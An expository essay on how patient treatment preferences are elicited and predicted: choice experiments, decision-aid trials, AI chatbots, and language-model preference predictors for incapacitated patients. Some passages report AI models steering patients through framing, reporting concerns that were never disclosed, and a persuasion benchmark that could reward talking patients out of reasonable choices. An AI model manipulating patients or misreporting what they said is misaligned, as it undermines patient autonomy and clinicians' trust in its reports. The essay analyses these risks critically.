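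Seven of the studies compared decisional conflict after one of these exercises with decisional conflict after an alternative, such as educational material or a different exercise. According to the review's discussion section, the exercise did better than educational material or plain reflection in three of them. But the results section reports no difference for one of the three, a study of knee osteoarthritis, so the true count may be two. Eleven studies looked at whether patients' choices matched their stated preferences, but only two recorded the intended choice both before and after the exercise. Van Til and colleagues conclude that the evidence is too sparse and mixed to recommend any one method.

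Patients can also make a better decision without feeling better about it. *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid* (Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues, 2024) found that a values clarification exercise made choices more consistent with patients' values but did not make patients feel clearer or less conflicted. This may be because the exercise showed some patients that their favourite treatment conflicted with something they cared about. Conversely, an angina patient who wrongly believes that PCI prevents heart attacks may have no doubts about choosing it. If a study has to rely on one measure, concordance between choices and values is therefore more informative than decisional conflict.

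### A discrete choice question

In a *discrete choice experiment*, patients choose repeatedly between hypothetical treatments, and the analyst infers what matters to them from the pattern of choices. A question about arthritis drugs might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the drug controls your symptoms | 80% | 60% |
| Risk of a serious infection each year | 4% | 1% |

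Treatment A offers 20 percentage points more benefit than treatment B and 3 points more risk. Suppose 73% of patients choose A. In a second question, A's infection risk rises to 7%, 6 points more than B's, and only 27% choose A.

The usual model is the one that Chandak and colleagues used to infer the priorities of language models. If *p* is the share of patients who choose A, *b* the weight on a point of benefit and *r* the weight on a point of risk, then

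ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = *b* × (extra benefit of A) − *r* × (extra risk of A).

For *p* = 73% the left side is about 1, and for 27% it is about −1. The two questions therefore give

20*b* − 3*r* = 1 and 20*b* − 6*r* = −1.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 3*r* = 2, so *r* is about 0.67 and *b* is 0.15. For this group, one point of infection risk counts as much as about 4.4 points of benefit (0.67/0.15). Real experiments include more features and questions, so no set of weights fits every answer exactly. Software instead estimates the weights that make the observed answers most likely.

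The analyst can then apply the weights to real drugs. If one drug controls symptoms in 75% of patients and has a 3% infection risk, and another controls them in 60% and has a 1% risk, the first drug's score is higher by 15 × 0.15 − 2 × 0.67, or about 0.92. By the formula, about 71% of patients would choose the first drug. The other 29% may have different values, or some may have answered carelessly, and the analyst can't tell which from the pooled weights.

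A single patient provides much less data. If she chooses A in the first question and B in the second, her answers show only that a point of risk is worth between 3.3 and 6.7 points of benefit to her. The natural next question gives A an extra risk between 3 and 6 points. *Adaptive conjoint analysis*, the most common method in van Til's review, uses earlier answers to pick later questions in roughly this way. Analysts often fill the remaining gaps with data from other patients, which pulls the estimate for an unusual patient towards the average.

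According to ISPOR's *Unlocking Patient Preferences*, a summary of a commentary by Semra Ozdemir and colleagues, consistent choices may mean that a patient is ready to decide, while inconsistent ones can be a sign that they need more information or time. Checking for consistency could help clinicians recognise an unformed preference before anyone acts on it. The summary warns that the tasks can be hard for patients who are under stress or have difficulty understanding health information.

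The designer's choice of features also limits which preferences patients can express in an exercise, which is a good reason to have an open conversation first. Patients could add a feature of their own in only three of the 50 studies in van Til's review.

### Best-worst scaling and a comparison of five methods

*Best-worst scaling* is less demanding for patients. In its simplest form, a patient sees a short list, such as reducing symptoms, avoiding side effects and how the drug is taken, and marks the most and least important items. After several such lists, the analyst can score each item by how often the patient chose it as most important minus how often they chose it as least important. But the list doesn't specify whether "avoiding side effects" means avoiding a 1% or a 7% risk of infection, and the arthritis patients switched treatments between figures like these. In more elaborate versions,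 each item has a level or patients compare whole treatments, which makes the method more like a discrete choice experiment.

Fusiak, Wolkenstein and Hoffmann (2025), in *Assessing patient preferences for medical decision making*, had 123 people try five methods on the same imaginary decision about a severe, progressive disease. The methods were best-worst scaling, direct weighting (dividing 100 points among the features), the standard gamble, the time trade-off and PAPRIKA. PAPRIKA asks people to choose between pairs of treatments that differ in two features, so its questions are similar to the one about arthritis drugs, but the study did not include a discrete choice experiment.

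Participants rated five methods from 1 to 5 on how well each let them express which treatment they preferred. PAPRIKA scored 4.0, the standard gamble 3.6, the time trade-off 3.5, direct weighting 3.3 and best-worst scaling 3.1. Participants found direct weighting and best-worst scaling the simplest but least useful. They did not find any of the five very complex, with average ratings for "too complex" between 1.6 and 2.1. Most (82%) could imagine using at least one of the methods in real care.

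The participants were comfortable with questionnaires, since 59% had a university degree and more than half of those who started the survey did not finish it. The study did not measure knowledge, decisional conflict or preference concordance. A method that patients find expressive might still lead to the wrong treatment, so the results are better evidence of which methods patients will tolerate than of which methods work.

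### Can AI address what matters to a patient?

Weinstein and Gurel draw a strong conclusion from their experience. A friend with conflicting advice from two doctors and an AI tool, which said he or she might need surgery, asked one of them what to do. The two physicians think the right response is "What matters most to you?", and they call this the question AI "is unable to address". AI can calculate probabilities, they argue, but it can't determine what those probabilities mean to a particular person. (Weinstein is also global head of Health Futures at Microsoft, which develops medical AI.)

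Weinstein and Gurel are partly right, because no calculation from scans and blood tests can reveal that somebody wants to visit grandchildren, or settle how much a long recovery should matter to them. But a doctor who has not asked doesn't know these things either, and a language model can ask. Liu, An and Mihalcea (2025), in *Patient-Centered RAG for Oncology Visit Aid*, turned the Ottawa Personal Decision Guide, an established guide to health decisions, into an interactive system for cancer patients. It looks up medical information as needed, helps patients clarify their values and drafts questions for them to take to the doctor. If Weinstein and Gurel mean that AI cannot ask patients what they want at all, systems like this one show that they are wrong. Researchers can test how well AI asks.

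*MedConceal* (Han, Chan and colleagues, 2026) is such a test, with 300 cases based on conversations between patients and doctors on Reddit. In each case, a simulated patient has concerns that the clinician can't see, such as a false belief about a treatment, a fear, trouble understanding the doctor or a worry about cost. Software scores each message from the clinician on ten features, including how well it responds to emotion and leaves room for the patient to talk. The patient reveals a concern once the running score is high enough, or stays moderately high for several turns. Reading out the benchmark's categories of concern does not count.

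The researchers recruited 159 clinicians online, whose conversations averaged 8.2 turns. Five AI models worked through the same cases twice, once with eight turns and once with up to 20. Each clinician or model then reported the patient's concerns. The table shows the share of concerns that came out in the conversation and the share that the clinician or model correctly reported.

| | Surfaced, about 8 turns | Reported, about 8 turns | Surfaced, up to 20 turns | Reported, up to 20 turns |
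|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 56% | 41% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52% | 51% | 54% | 56% |
| Llama3-OpenBioLLM-8B | 52% | 8% | 94% | 47% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 43% | 11% | 93% | 6% |
| Doctor-R1 | 35% | 45% | 76% | 21% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 41% | 25% | 44% |

In conversations of similar length, the clinicians drew out the most concerns, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a small medical model close behind. Two small models drew out over 90% when they had more time, so the claim that AI can't address what matters doesn't hold in this setting. However, Qwen-3.5-9B drew out 93% of concerns but reported only 6%, so a doctor who relied on its report would have missed nearly all of them.

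GPT-5.2, by contrast, surfaced only a quarter of the concerns but reported as many as the clinicians did, apparently by guessing. It scored 0.54 on a measure of correct findings that the patient had never disclosed, compared with 0.23 for the clinicians. A correct guess can prompt a useful question, but a patient who has not mentioned a worry about money may be unhappy to find it in their notes.

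The results are hard to apply to a clinic because the patient was simulated. The software opens up in response to a fixed set of signals, so sending many suitable messages may work better on it than on a frightened person. Most of the clinicians were early in their careers, and they communicated by typing and had ten minutes. The hidden concerns are also closer to obstacles and beliefs than to values. For example, a doctor may know that a patient fears an anaesthetic without knowing how much pain relief would make up for it.

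### Persuasion is a different skill

In the second part of MedConceal, the clinician sees the treatment the patient initially prefers and a target plan. The clinician must then find the patient's main concern, address it and guide the patient towards the plan. Clinicians succeeded in 43% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 29% with eight turns, and Doctor-R1, a model trained to ask clinical questions, succeeded in 43% with 20 turns.

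This is useful when a patient refuses a treatment because of a false belief. But each case has a single target plan, taken from the original online discussion, and the score has no category for a patient who understands everything and still prefers something else. In a preference-sensitive decision, respecting that patient's choice would be the right outcome. Training a model to do well on this task could make it good at talking patients out of reasonable preferences.

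In the 65 cases where only the clinician succeeded, Doctor-R1 spent 89% of its turns reassuring the patient or explaining the plan, and under 1% asking about concerns. One patient with a knee injury lived on a remote island. The clinician found out that travel and cost were a problem and suggested a remote consultation. Doctor-R1 recommended seeing an orthopaedic specialist from the start, and the reasons this would be difficult never came up. Across all the conversations, software rated 76% of Doctor-R1's turns as clearly empathetic, compared with 23% of the clinicians'. Patients might easily mistake this empathy for an effort to find out what they want.

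So a fairer version of Weinstein and Gurel's claim would be that AI systems often fail to ask. This fits Seegmiller and colleagues' study of draft replies, in which models were weak at seeking more information. Developers can address this weakness.

### Trials of AI-supported decision aids

Trials with real patients are a better test than simulations, but most have not tested an AI that asks about preferences. The best known come from a clinic in Texas. In one, *Comparison of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Patient Decision Aid vs Educational Material*, Jayakumar, Moore and colleagues (2021) randomised patients with advanced knee osteoarthritis who might have a knee replacement. Both groups received educational material, and one also received a set of questions about preferences and a personalised forecast of how a replacement would turn out.

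The AI makes the forecast, using what it learned from the records of more than 700,000 people who had the operation. For the preference questions, patients use three ordinary rating scales to show how much lasting pain relief they want, how ready they are to take time off to recover, and how much surgical risk they would accept. One end of each scale points towards surgery and the other away from it.

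The first trial analysed 129 patients. The group given the full aid scored 69 out of 100 on a measure of how well the consultation covered options and preferences, compared with 49 for the group given education alone. Among the patients randomised, concordance was 76% with the full aid and 64% with education alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

*Shared decision making using digital twins in knee osteoarthritis care* (Jayakumar, Rathouz and colleagues, 2025), a second trial, with 201 patients, found a smaller gain on the same measure of the consultation (84 against 71) but a clearer difference in concordance (91% against 76%). Decisional conflict was also lower, though it was minimal in both groups (1.0 and 3.3). The two groups gave nearly the same answers on a separate questionnaire about whether the clinician had listened to what mattered to them and acted on it. In the first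 trial, the group with the full aid had given better ratings on this questionnaire.

Concordance here seems to mean that patients got the treatment they had said they wanted. That matters, but patients can request a treatment that doesn't fit their values. Neither trial can show what the AI contributed, because the patients who received the forecast also answered the preference questions. A third group that answered the questions but received no forecast would have separated the two effects.

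The second trial found an improvement in knee health that is hard to believe at face value. Six to nine months later, the group with the full aid scored about 22 points better on a 100-point scale, compared with a relative gain of 5 points in the first trial. About ten more patients in a hundred had a knee replacement, but even if each of those operations added 40 points, the group's average would rise by only 4. Jayakumar and colleagues suggest that patients were more engaged and stuck to their treatment better. But patients knew which group they were in and rated their own knees, so the trial needs repeating elsewhere before anyone relies on a benefit of that size.

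Trials of conversational AI are newer, and their results are mixed:

- Wood, O'Sullivan and Tunitsky-Bitton (2026), in *Chatbot Use by Patients Seeking Urogynecologic Consultation*, randomised 125 patients to use ChatGPT-4o before their visit, after it or not at all. Decisional conflict was low in every group and did not differ, either straight away or three months later. The patients put questions to the chatbot about their condition, so the trial tested it as a source of information more than as a way of finding out what they wanted. Its replies also read at the level of the last two years of American high school.
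- Lum, Dallas-Orr and colleagues (2026), in *Conversations in Health-Literacy using AI-Technology in OsteoArthritis (CHAT-OA)*, gave patients with hip or knee osteoarthritis a chatbot that tailored its explanations to their goals. In preliminary results from 51 patients, those who used it were clearer about their values (8.3 against 22.6, where lower is better). That is a large difference, but the study is small, and it tested several scores that only just passed the usual bar for significance.
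- *Development and feasibility testing of a conversational chatbot supporting genetic education* describes a pilot trial of a chatbot for people considering genetic tests for hereditary cancer. Average decisional conflict was 33 in the chatbot group and 53 in the comparison group. The researchers describe the trial as too small to settle the question.

The largest trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, randomised 2,069 patients in two health centres but did not focus on preferences. A model interviewed patients before they saw a specialist and wrote a referral report. Consultations averaged just over three minutes with the model and under four and a half without it, a 29% reduction, and patients found communication easier. The trial shows that a model can interview patients on its own in busy clinics. Whether this also helps reveal what patients want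 depends on how doctors use the time saved.

*An LLM-based decision aid for collaborative decision-making in juvenile idiopathic arthritis* reports early evidence that a model helped patients think about their preferences and prepare for appointments, but the model's treatment recommendations often did not match those of specialists. It is sensible to use such a system to prepare patients and leave treatment recommendations to doctors. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* concludes that the evidence across the field justifies interest, but not a general claim that AI improves shared decision making.

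### Preferences that form during the conversation

A patient without a settled preference is easily influenced by how someone describes the options. In a classic 1982 study, *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies*, Barbara McNeil, Stephen Pauker and colleagues asked people to imagine they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Surgery offered better odds of being alive after five years but carried a risk of death during or soon after the operation. Some people read that 90 of 100 patients survive surgery, and others that 10 of 100 die. In the first group, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% in the second.

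About a quarter of the respondents would have chosen differently because of the wording alone. The study included patients, graduate students and physicians, and the wording affected all three groups. A doctor who checks an AI's summary may therefore miss a slanted description, since the wording may influence the doctor too.

A chatbot has more opportunities than a leaflet to influence a patient because it selects which option to mention first, which risks to explain and what to ask next, and it adapts to each reply. Allen, Levy and Wilkinson warn of this kind of influence when they write that models might steer patients towards particular values, which can happen without any false statement. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* makes the same point about reproductive counselling, where an accurate but unbalanced answer can push a patient towards one choice. *Patient-initiated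 conversational AI between appointments in breast cancer care* notes that a chatbot may also shape how a patient sees the options before anyone has checked which operations are suitable for her. She could then arrive at the clinic already preferring an operation that her tumour rules out.

Patients and AI systems can also influence each other. *Inter-Model Variability of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in Treatment Recommendations*, a study of brain aneurysms that have not burst, raises the possibility that anxious patients will ask leading questions and receive agreeable answers. A patient who writes "Shouldn't I just have this fixed?" could become more certain with every reply. The researchers did not test this but list it as a question for future work.

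The closest experimental evidence comes from outside medicine. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl had people read advice from ChatGPT for or against sacrificing one person to save five. Readers' judgements moved towards the advice, even when they knew it came from a chatbot, and they underestimated how much it had influenced them. Patients making a decision about their own prostate may have firmer views than people judging a moral puzzle about strangers, or may be more anxious for guidance. But the finding suggests that asking patients whether a chatbot swayed them won't reveal how often it happens.

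### Which safeguards have researchers tested?

Balanced decision aids have by far the most evidence behind them. Their developers fix the content in advance, so others can check whether it covers every reasonable option and presents the risks fairly. Some are still slanted. Jayakumar and colleagues note that many aids for knee osteoarthritis lack an explicit wait-and-see option, which may help explain why some have increased surgery. Randomised trials also support explicit values clarification, though the benefit is small. In both Texas trials, surgeons went through the personalised report with the patient, but neither trial compared this with patients reading the report alone.

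None of these trials tested whether a safeguard stops a chatbot from steering someone. Basu tried prompts meant to make a model follow preferences a patient had already stated, and they made no clear difference. Other proposals are plausible but untested for this purpose. A model could give both survival and death rates, ask about the patient's goals before describing what most people choose, or vary which treatment it mentions first. Weinstein and Gurel suggest that patients ask three questions of any AI recommendation: who the option is best for, what the system doesn't know about them, and what happens if they wait or choose differently.

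Researchers could test all of these safeguards with a version of McNeil's design. They would randomly assign patients with the same condition to chatbots that give the same facts but present either surgery or monitoring first, then compare the patients' choices. If the order changes those choices, the researchers could add a safeguard and see whether the difference goes away.

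## Can AI predict what patients would want when they cannot say?

Conversations, decision aids and choice exercises all need a patient who can answer. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes the case of S, a married woman of 26 who collapses at home with a cardiac arrest. Doctors restart her heart, but her brain has gone too long without oxygen. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial nutrition and hydration. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted.

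### Advance directives and substituted judgment

People can prepare for this with an *advance directive*, a document that records which treatments they would accept or refuse if they lost the capacity to decide. Most people never write one, and a directive often doesn't cover the situation its author ends up in. If S had written only that she did not want a ventilator, her doctors could not tell from the directive whether she would accept a feeding tube.

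Clinicians may also never see the document, because they often cannot get hold of forms completed elsewhere (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025, *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*). *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which the care orders in medical records agreed with patients' stated end-of-life preferences only 30.2% of the time. Better prediction would not have helped the patients whose orders didn't match, because they had already said what they wanted.

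If the patient left no directive, a surrogate usually decides. In many countries the surrogate's task is *substituted judgment*, choosing what the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this into a question of fact (what would the patient decide if she could?) and a moral claim (that her answer should determine her treatment). A prediction can only help with the question of fact. The main alternative to substituted judgment is the *best-interest standard*, under which the surrogate chooses what is best for the patient's welfare.

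Deciding for a patient can do lasting harm to the surrogate. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (Howard, Rivlin and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which a third of surrogates for intensive care patients developed symptoms of post-traumatic stress. Among those who had made end-of-life decisions, the figure was nearly 82%. Much of the distress comes from not knowing what the patient wanted, so supporters of preference predictors hope the tools will make surrogates' decisions more accurate and easier to bear.

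### How often surrogates are right

The usual figure for surrogates' accuracy, 68%, comes from *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006), which reviewed 16 studies of 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The patients said which treatments they would want in imagined situations, and the surrogates separately guessed their answers. One question was whether the patient would want doctors to try to revive them if their heart stopped after a stroke had left them in a coma for months, unable to breathe without a machine and unlikely to wake. The 68% figure covers 151 scenarios and 19,526 pairs of answers.

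Surrogates' 68% accuracy doesn't show how much they know about the particular person they speak for. If 70% of people would refuse a treatment, anyone who always guesses "refuse" will be right 70% of the time without knowing anything about the patient. The 50% that random guessing would achieve, which writers on the subject often use for comparison, is therefore too low a standard.

The 2006 review found that surrogates did no better if the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment with them beforehand. Other evidence on discussion is mixed. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a later review, lists a 1994 study of 50 pairs in which earlier discussion was associated with clearly higher accuracy, and a 1997 study in which surrogates did better after listening to the patient talk about their values. Surrogates' agreement with patients in that review ranged from 33% to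 100%, with a median of 71%. But *I Wish I Knew* describes research on couples in which people who had taken part in advance care planning were no better at reporting their partner's preferences. Talking may help if it covers the right things, but nobody has found a reliable way to ensure that it does.

### Predicting from similar people

In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler tested whether a simple rule could predict patients' wishes as well as the surrogates. The rule predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if it offered at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would refuse it otherwise. They based the rule on surveys of Americans, including one in which 75% of 1,311 adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance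 of recovery.

The researchers could apply the rule only to scenarios that described the treatment and its likely result. In those, the rule matched patients' answers 78.5% of the time, and surrogates matched them 78.4% of the time. The researchers think both figures are above 68% because these scenarios were easier. The rule used only the patient's prognosis, yet it did as well as surrogates who had often known the patient for decades.

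Surrogates may still add useful information. The rule is wrong about every patient with unusual wishes, such as someone who would want treatment even in a permanent coma, and those may be the patients whose wishes their families can predict better than the rule does. Two methods with the same average accuracy can be wrong about different patients, and using both could then be more accurate than using either alone.

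Annette Rid and David Wendler developed the idea into a full proposal in 2014, the *patient preference predictor*. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes its design, which works roughly as follows:

1. Researchers survey a large sample of the public. They ask which treatments people would want in various situations and record their age, education, religion, health, attitudes and relevant experiences.
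2. A statistical model learns which of these characteristics go with which choices.
3. When a patient loses capacity, a clinician enters the patient's characteristics and medical situation.
4. The model estimates the probability that the patient would want each treatment.

Shalowitz and colleagues give the example of a 70-year-old Native American man with a PhD and severe Alzheimer's disease who develops pneumonia. If 90% of similar people would refuse antibiotics, that is strong evidence that he would too. If only 55% would, the family has learned almost nothing about his wishes. A good system would show the percentage so the family can see how strong the evidence is.

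*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke and colleagues, 2025) describes the first predictor built with machine learning. The researchers used the answers of 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey on ageing to predict whether each person would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic data, another used information that a hospital would probably have on record, and a third added more detail about the person's preferences. The researchers repeatedly trained the models on four fifths of the participants and tested them on the rest.

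All three models were more accurate than the participants' own partners, and average accuracy reached 70.6%. This is the strongest test so far because it used a representative sample and compared the models with people who would often be the surrogates. However, it covered only one treatment, and even at its best a model was wrong about nearly three people in ten. How impressive the 70.6% is depends on how evenly people were split over CPR, as with the surrogates' 68%.

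### Predicting from the patient's own words

A population-based predictor might predict that most young women like S would refuse tube feeding. Her parents could object that this prediction describes other women. Earp and colleagues (2024) proposed the *personalised patient preference predictor*, or P4, to address this objection.

To build a P4, developers start with a general language model and *fine-tune* it, which means training it further on a smaller collection of text. Here, that text is by or about S, and could include her emails, blog posts, medical records and transcripts of conversations with her doctors. Ideally it would also include answers she gave, while she was well, to questions about treatment or to a discrete choice experiment. Relatives could answer questions about her too. Developers can give medically relevant material more weight by showing it to the model more often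 during training.

The family or clinicians would then describe S's situation to the model and ask what she would choose. It might predict that she would want feeding to continue, even though most women her age would not. Earp and colleagues also want the model to estimate how strong and how certain her preference is, and how she would want the decision made, for instance how much say her family should have.

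The P4 was still a plan in April 2026, when Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues wrote in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that they had not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype. They cite the Swiss predictor as a promising early system related to the P4, but it didn't use a language model or anyone's personal writing, so it can't show whether emails and blog posts can be used to predict what treatment a person would want.

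### Tests of language models

Some researchers have tested parts of the idea. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-4 data from a discrete choice experiment on cancer treatment. The options differed in expected survival, the chance of living a long time, limits on health and cost to the patient. Given 28 of a patient's choices, GPT-4 predicted another 20 with 70.5% accuracy. When the researchers varied the number of examples, accuracy was 53% with five and 64% with ten, and adding more helped much less.

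Cheng and colleagues describe this result as comparable to that of human surrogates, but the surrogates were guessing what real people wanted, whereas the 50 patients here were synthetic. The researchers generated the patients' answers from those of real people with a history of cancer. In a follow-up, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, the team describes the earlier result as predicting average choices from data in which preferences were much the same. A personalised predictor would have to predict the choices of individuals who differ, and the team says it remains unclear whether language models can do that.

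In Singapore, Sim and colleagues built a prototype called ACPAgent, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, and tried it with 15 people aged 41 to 68. The participants first chose the activities and goals of care that mattered to them, and rated how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then worked through five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life with relatives who disagree. In each, they decided about CPR, read the system's recommendation and reasons, and said whether they agreed. Their feedback went into the prompt for the next scenario.

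Participants agreed with the system's recommendation in 65 of 75 cases (86.7%). In nine of those 65, the participant had first chosen the opposite and agreed after reading the system's reasoning. The recommendation matched participants' first choices in 56 of 75 cases, about 75%. This lower figure is the relevant one for a patient in a coma, who can't read the reasoning and change her mind.

Personalisation contributed little even to the 75%. Based on the participants' recorded choices, a rule that predicted the most common answer to each scenario for everyone would have been right 53 times out of 75 (71%). This slightly overstates the rule's accuracy, because the most common answers were taken from the same 15 people it was tested on. With so few people, a difference of three answers could easily be chance. Sim and colleagues built the prototype mainly to learn how people would want such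 a system to behave, and it served that purpose. The National University of Singapore's web page for its own project, NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, gives the 86.7% but omits that it includes people who changed their minds.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) describes a similar experiment on a decision about other people. The task is to choose which of two patients should receive a kidney, based on their ages, how many children depend on them and how much they drank before they fell ill. The researchers showed language models some of a person's decisions, told the models to represent that person's values and asked for the next choice.

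The task is a useful minimum test, because if a language model couldn't infer someone's priorities from a list of clear decisions, there would be little reason to expect it to infer them from old emails. But since the task concerns strangers, success would not show that a model can predict what people want for themselves at the end of life. A simple statistical model could attempt the same task, since each patient is described by three numbers and the model only has to learn how much weight a person gives to each. Researchers should include one as a comparison whenever people have answered structured questions, so they can tell whether the language model adds anything.

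### How sure does a prediction have to be?

Accuracy figures give equal weight to feeding S against her wishes and letting her die when she would have wanted to live. A family might consider the second error three times as bad. The threshold formula for treating a possible disease also applies here, with the probability of disease replaced by the probability that the patient wants treatment. The threshold is then 1/(1 + 3), or 25%, so her doctors should continue feeding her unless the chance that she would want it is below that. If a predictor is 70% sure that she would refuse, there is still a 30% chance that she would want feeding, so it should continue.

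If someone thinks that years in a vegetative state against one's will are three times as bad as an unwanted death, their threshold would be 75%, and the same prediction would strongly favour stopping. So using a predictor still requires a value judgement, which ideally would also be the patient's. Earp and colleagues (2026) accept that it is an open question how accurate a P4 must be, both for the families who would use it and for whoever pays to build it.

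### From imagined choices to real illness

Every test described here compares a prediction with what someone said about an imagined situation. There is no way to directly check a prediction against what an incapacitated patient wants. Earp and colleagues (2026) explain that waiting for patients to recover doesn't fully solve this, because many never do. Those who recover may have been changed by the illness, so they may answer differently than they would have before.

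A healthy person who imagines needing a breathing tube is also guessing about something they have never experienced. Illness can make people more or less willing to live with a disability than they expected. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review of research on end-of-life preferences in which most patients' preferences stayed stable but about 30% of patients changed theirs unpredictably.

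A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a predictor is right 70% of the time about a yes-or-no choice that people made while healthy, and that 30% of them would choose differently once they were ill. If the predictor's errors are unrelated to the changes, it will be right about the ill patient when it was right before and the preference held, or when it was wrong before and the preference switched:

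0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58.

An accuracy of 70% in the study would fall to 58% at the bedside. The real loss could be smaller, because the review's 30% is the share of patients who changed their minds, not the share of choices that changed. Changing preferences are also a problem for human surrogates, and Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that stress and grief make surrogates less accurate in real cases than in studies. Stress and grief don't affect a predictor, so its advantage over families might be larger in hospital than in studies, but nobody has measured this.

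Earp and colleagues suggest studying people who are likely to lose capacity soon. Researchers could predict these people's choices from older data only, then compare the predictions with what they say shortly before losing capacity and, if they recover, afterwards. This would take years and many volunteers, but it would test predictions on people who are actually ill.

### Does a correct prediction respect the patient?

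Some philosophers would object to using a population-based predictor even if it were right about S. Stephen John has argued that decisions for someone who used to be autonomous should rest only on reasons and evidence that the person took into account, or would have. If S would have refused feeding because of her faith, then stopping it because of her age and education would follow her choice for reasons that were not hers. Others point out that patients may care how people decide for them. S might have preferred her husband to make the decision, even if he was more likely than the predictor to get it wrong.

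The P4 partly answers these objections, since it draws on material that reflects the patient's own reasons. The ethicists Georg Starke and Ralf Jox doubt that this is enough. They think respecting a patient means understanding the reasoning behind her preferences, which takes a shared history with her. Earp and colleagues (2026) reply that the answer depends on what "understanding" means. A P4 is unlikely to have conscious insight, but on some accounts a system can understand a line of reasoning without it.

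The dispute over understanding may matter less than it seems, because nobody has to treat the prediction as S's decision. Her husband can treat it as evidence, as he would a letter from an old friend of hers. The objection is much stronger if a hospital wants to act on the prediction directly. Shalowitz and colleagues listed replacing surrogates as a possible, more radical use.

A prediction could also gain real authority if the patient approved it in advance. Earp and colleagues report a suggestion by Ballantyne and Style that a P4 could draft an advance directive while the person is still well. The person could then correct any mistakes and approve the directive as their own statement. People might approve a plausible draft too readily, as some of the Singapore participants may have done, so the system should ask for their own answers before showing the draft.

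### "Unhelpful or unnecessary"

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that personal data can't make AI preference prediction worthwhile. If S's writings contain evidence about what she would want, her family should read it directly, because fine-tuning removes the context and turns both a joke to a friend ten years ago and a serious conversation last month into patterns in a model. If her writings contain nothing relevant, the model will still produce an answer from patterns in its general training data. It is then in effect a population-based predictor, though its answers may sound like her.

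She proposes a *patient preference retriever* instead. It would search a patient's messages and records for relevant statements and show them word for word, with the date, source and context. The family and doctors would see evidence for and against each option and weigh it themselves. S's husband might find a message S sent her sister about a television programme on comas, and he would know whether S tended to exaggerate to her.

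The argument works well against a P4 trained on emails and social media. It is weaker when the evidence is a pattern across many answers. Suppose a patient has made 28 choices between cancer treatments. No single choice shows what she would choose next, but together they may show that she gives up survival time to avoid disability. A retriever could only return the 28 answers, and her family would have to work out the pattern themselves. Marchegiani's two cases leave out situations like this, where the evidence is relevant but somebody has to combine it.

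The two sides also disagree about what an experiment outside medicine shows. Earp and colleagues cite a study that used interviews to simulate individual people and give its accuracy as about 85%, although that figure is relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers two weeks later. Marchegiani objects that the researchers put the interview transcript directly into the model's prompt. Years of messages may not fit into a prompt, and she expects a model fine-tuned on them to do worse. Both could be right, because language models may predict people fairly well from a long, purposeful interview but poorly from whatever those people happened to write online.

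Critics also note that a language model may change its answer when someone rewords the question. If it favoured stopping treatment under one wording and continuing it under another, families would have good reason to distrust it. Earp and colleagues answer that people are sensitive to framing too, as McNeil's lung cancer study showed, and that developers can test different wordings and combine the results. A hospital could also ask the question in several ways and withhold the prediction if the answers conflict.

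### Bias and privacy

The rule from 2007 shows how a predictor can be accurate on average but unfair to a minority. If 75% of people would refuse to be kept alive in a permanent coma, a rule that predicts refusal for everybody is wrong about the other 25%. Shalowitz and colleagues acknowledge that some cultural and religious groups systematically want different care at the end of life, so the errors would fall mainly on those groups. Adding religion or ancestry to the model could reduce the errors, but then S's treatment would depend partly on which groups she belongs to.

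Developers often test for fairness by checking that error rates are equal across groups, but groups with equal error rates can have different kinds of errors. A predictor could be wrong about 30% of patients in each of two groups, yet mostly recommend unwanted treatment in one and mostly withhold wanted treatment in the other. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) argues that fairness in these decisions also requires representing the patient's values and worldview faithfully. Personal data might help, but where the data are missing, a language model relies on its training text, which Marchegiani notes doesn't represent all cultures equally.

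A P4 also needs access to some of the most private things a person has written. Earp and colleagues (2024) would prefer the patient's advance permission but would accept the surrogate's if there is none. They would honour a request to leave out material such as old social media posts, but someone who never expected to lose capacity won't have made one. Critics also doubt that posts written for an audience show what a person really values. Marchegiani's retriever raises another privacy problem because it would show relatives S's actual words, possibly including messages she never meant them to read. Asking people in advance, with questions written for this purpose, avoids most of these problems.

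### What surrogates think

Howard and colleagues interviewed 26 people in the United States who had made at least one medical decision for an incapacitated adult in the previous three years. Twenty-one said they would support using a predictor if it improved accuracy. Several described it as a starting point. One woman who had made decisions for her husband over a long period compared it to getting a road map instead of a blank sheet of paper.

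The other five would not use one, even if its predictions were more accurate, because they based their decisions on the patient's best interests rather than on what the patient would have chosen.

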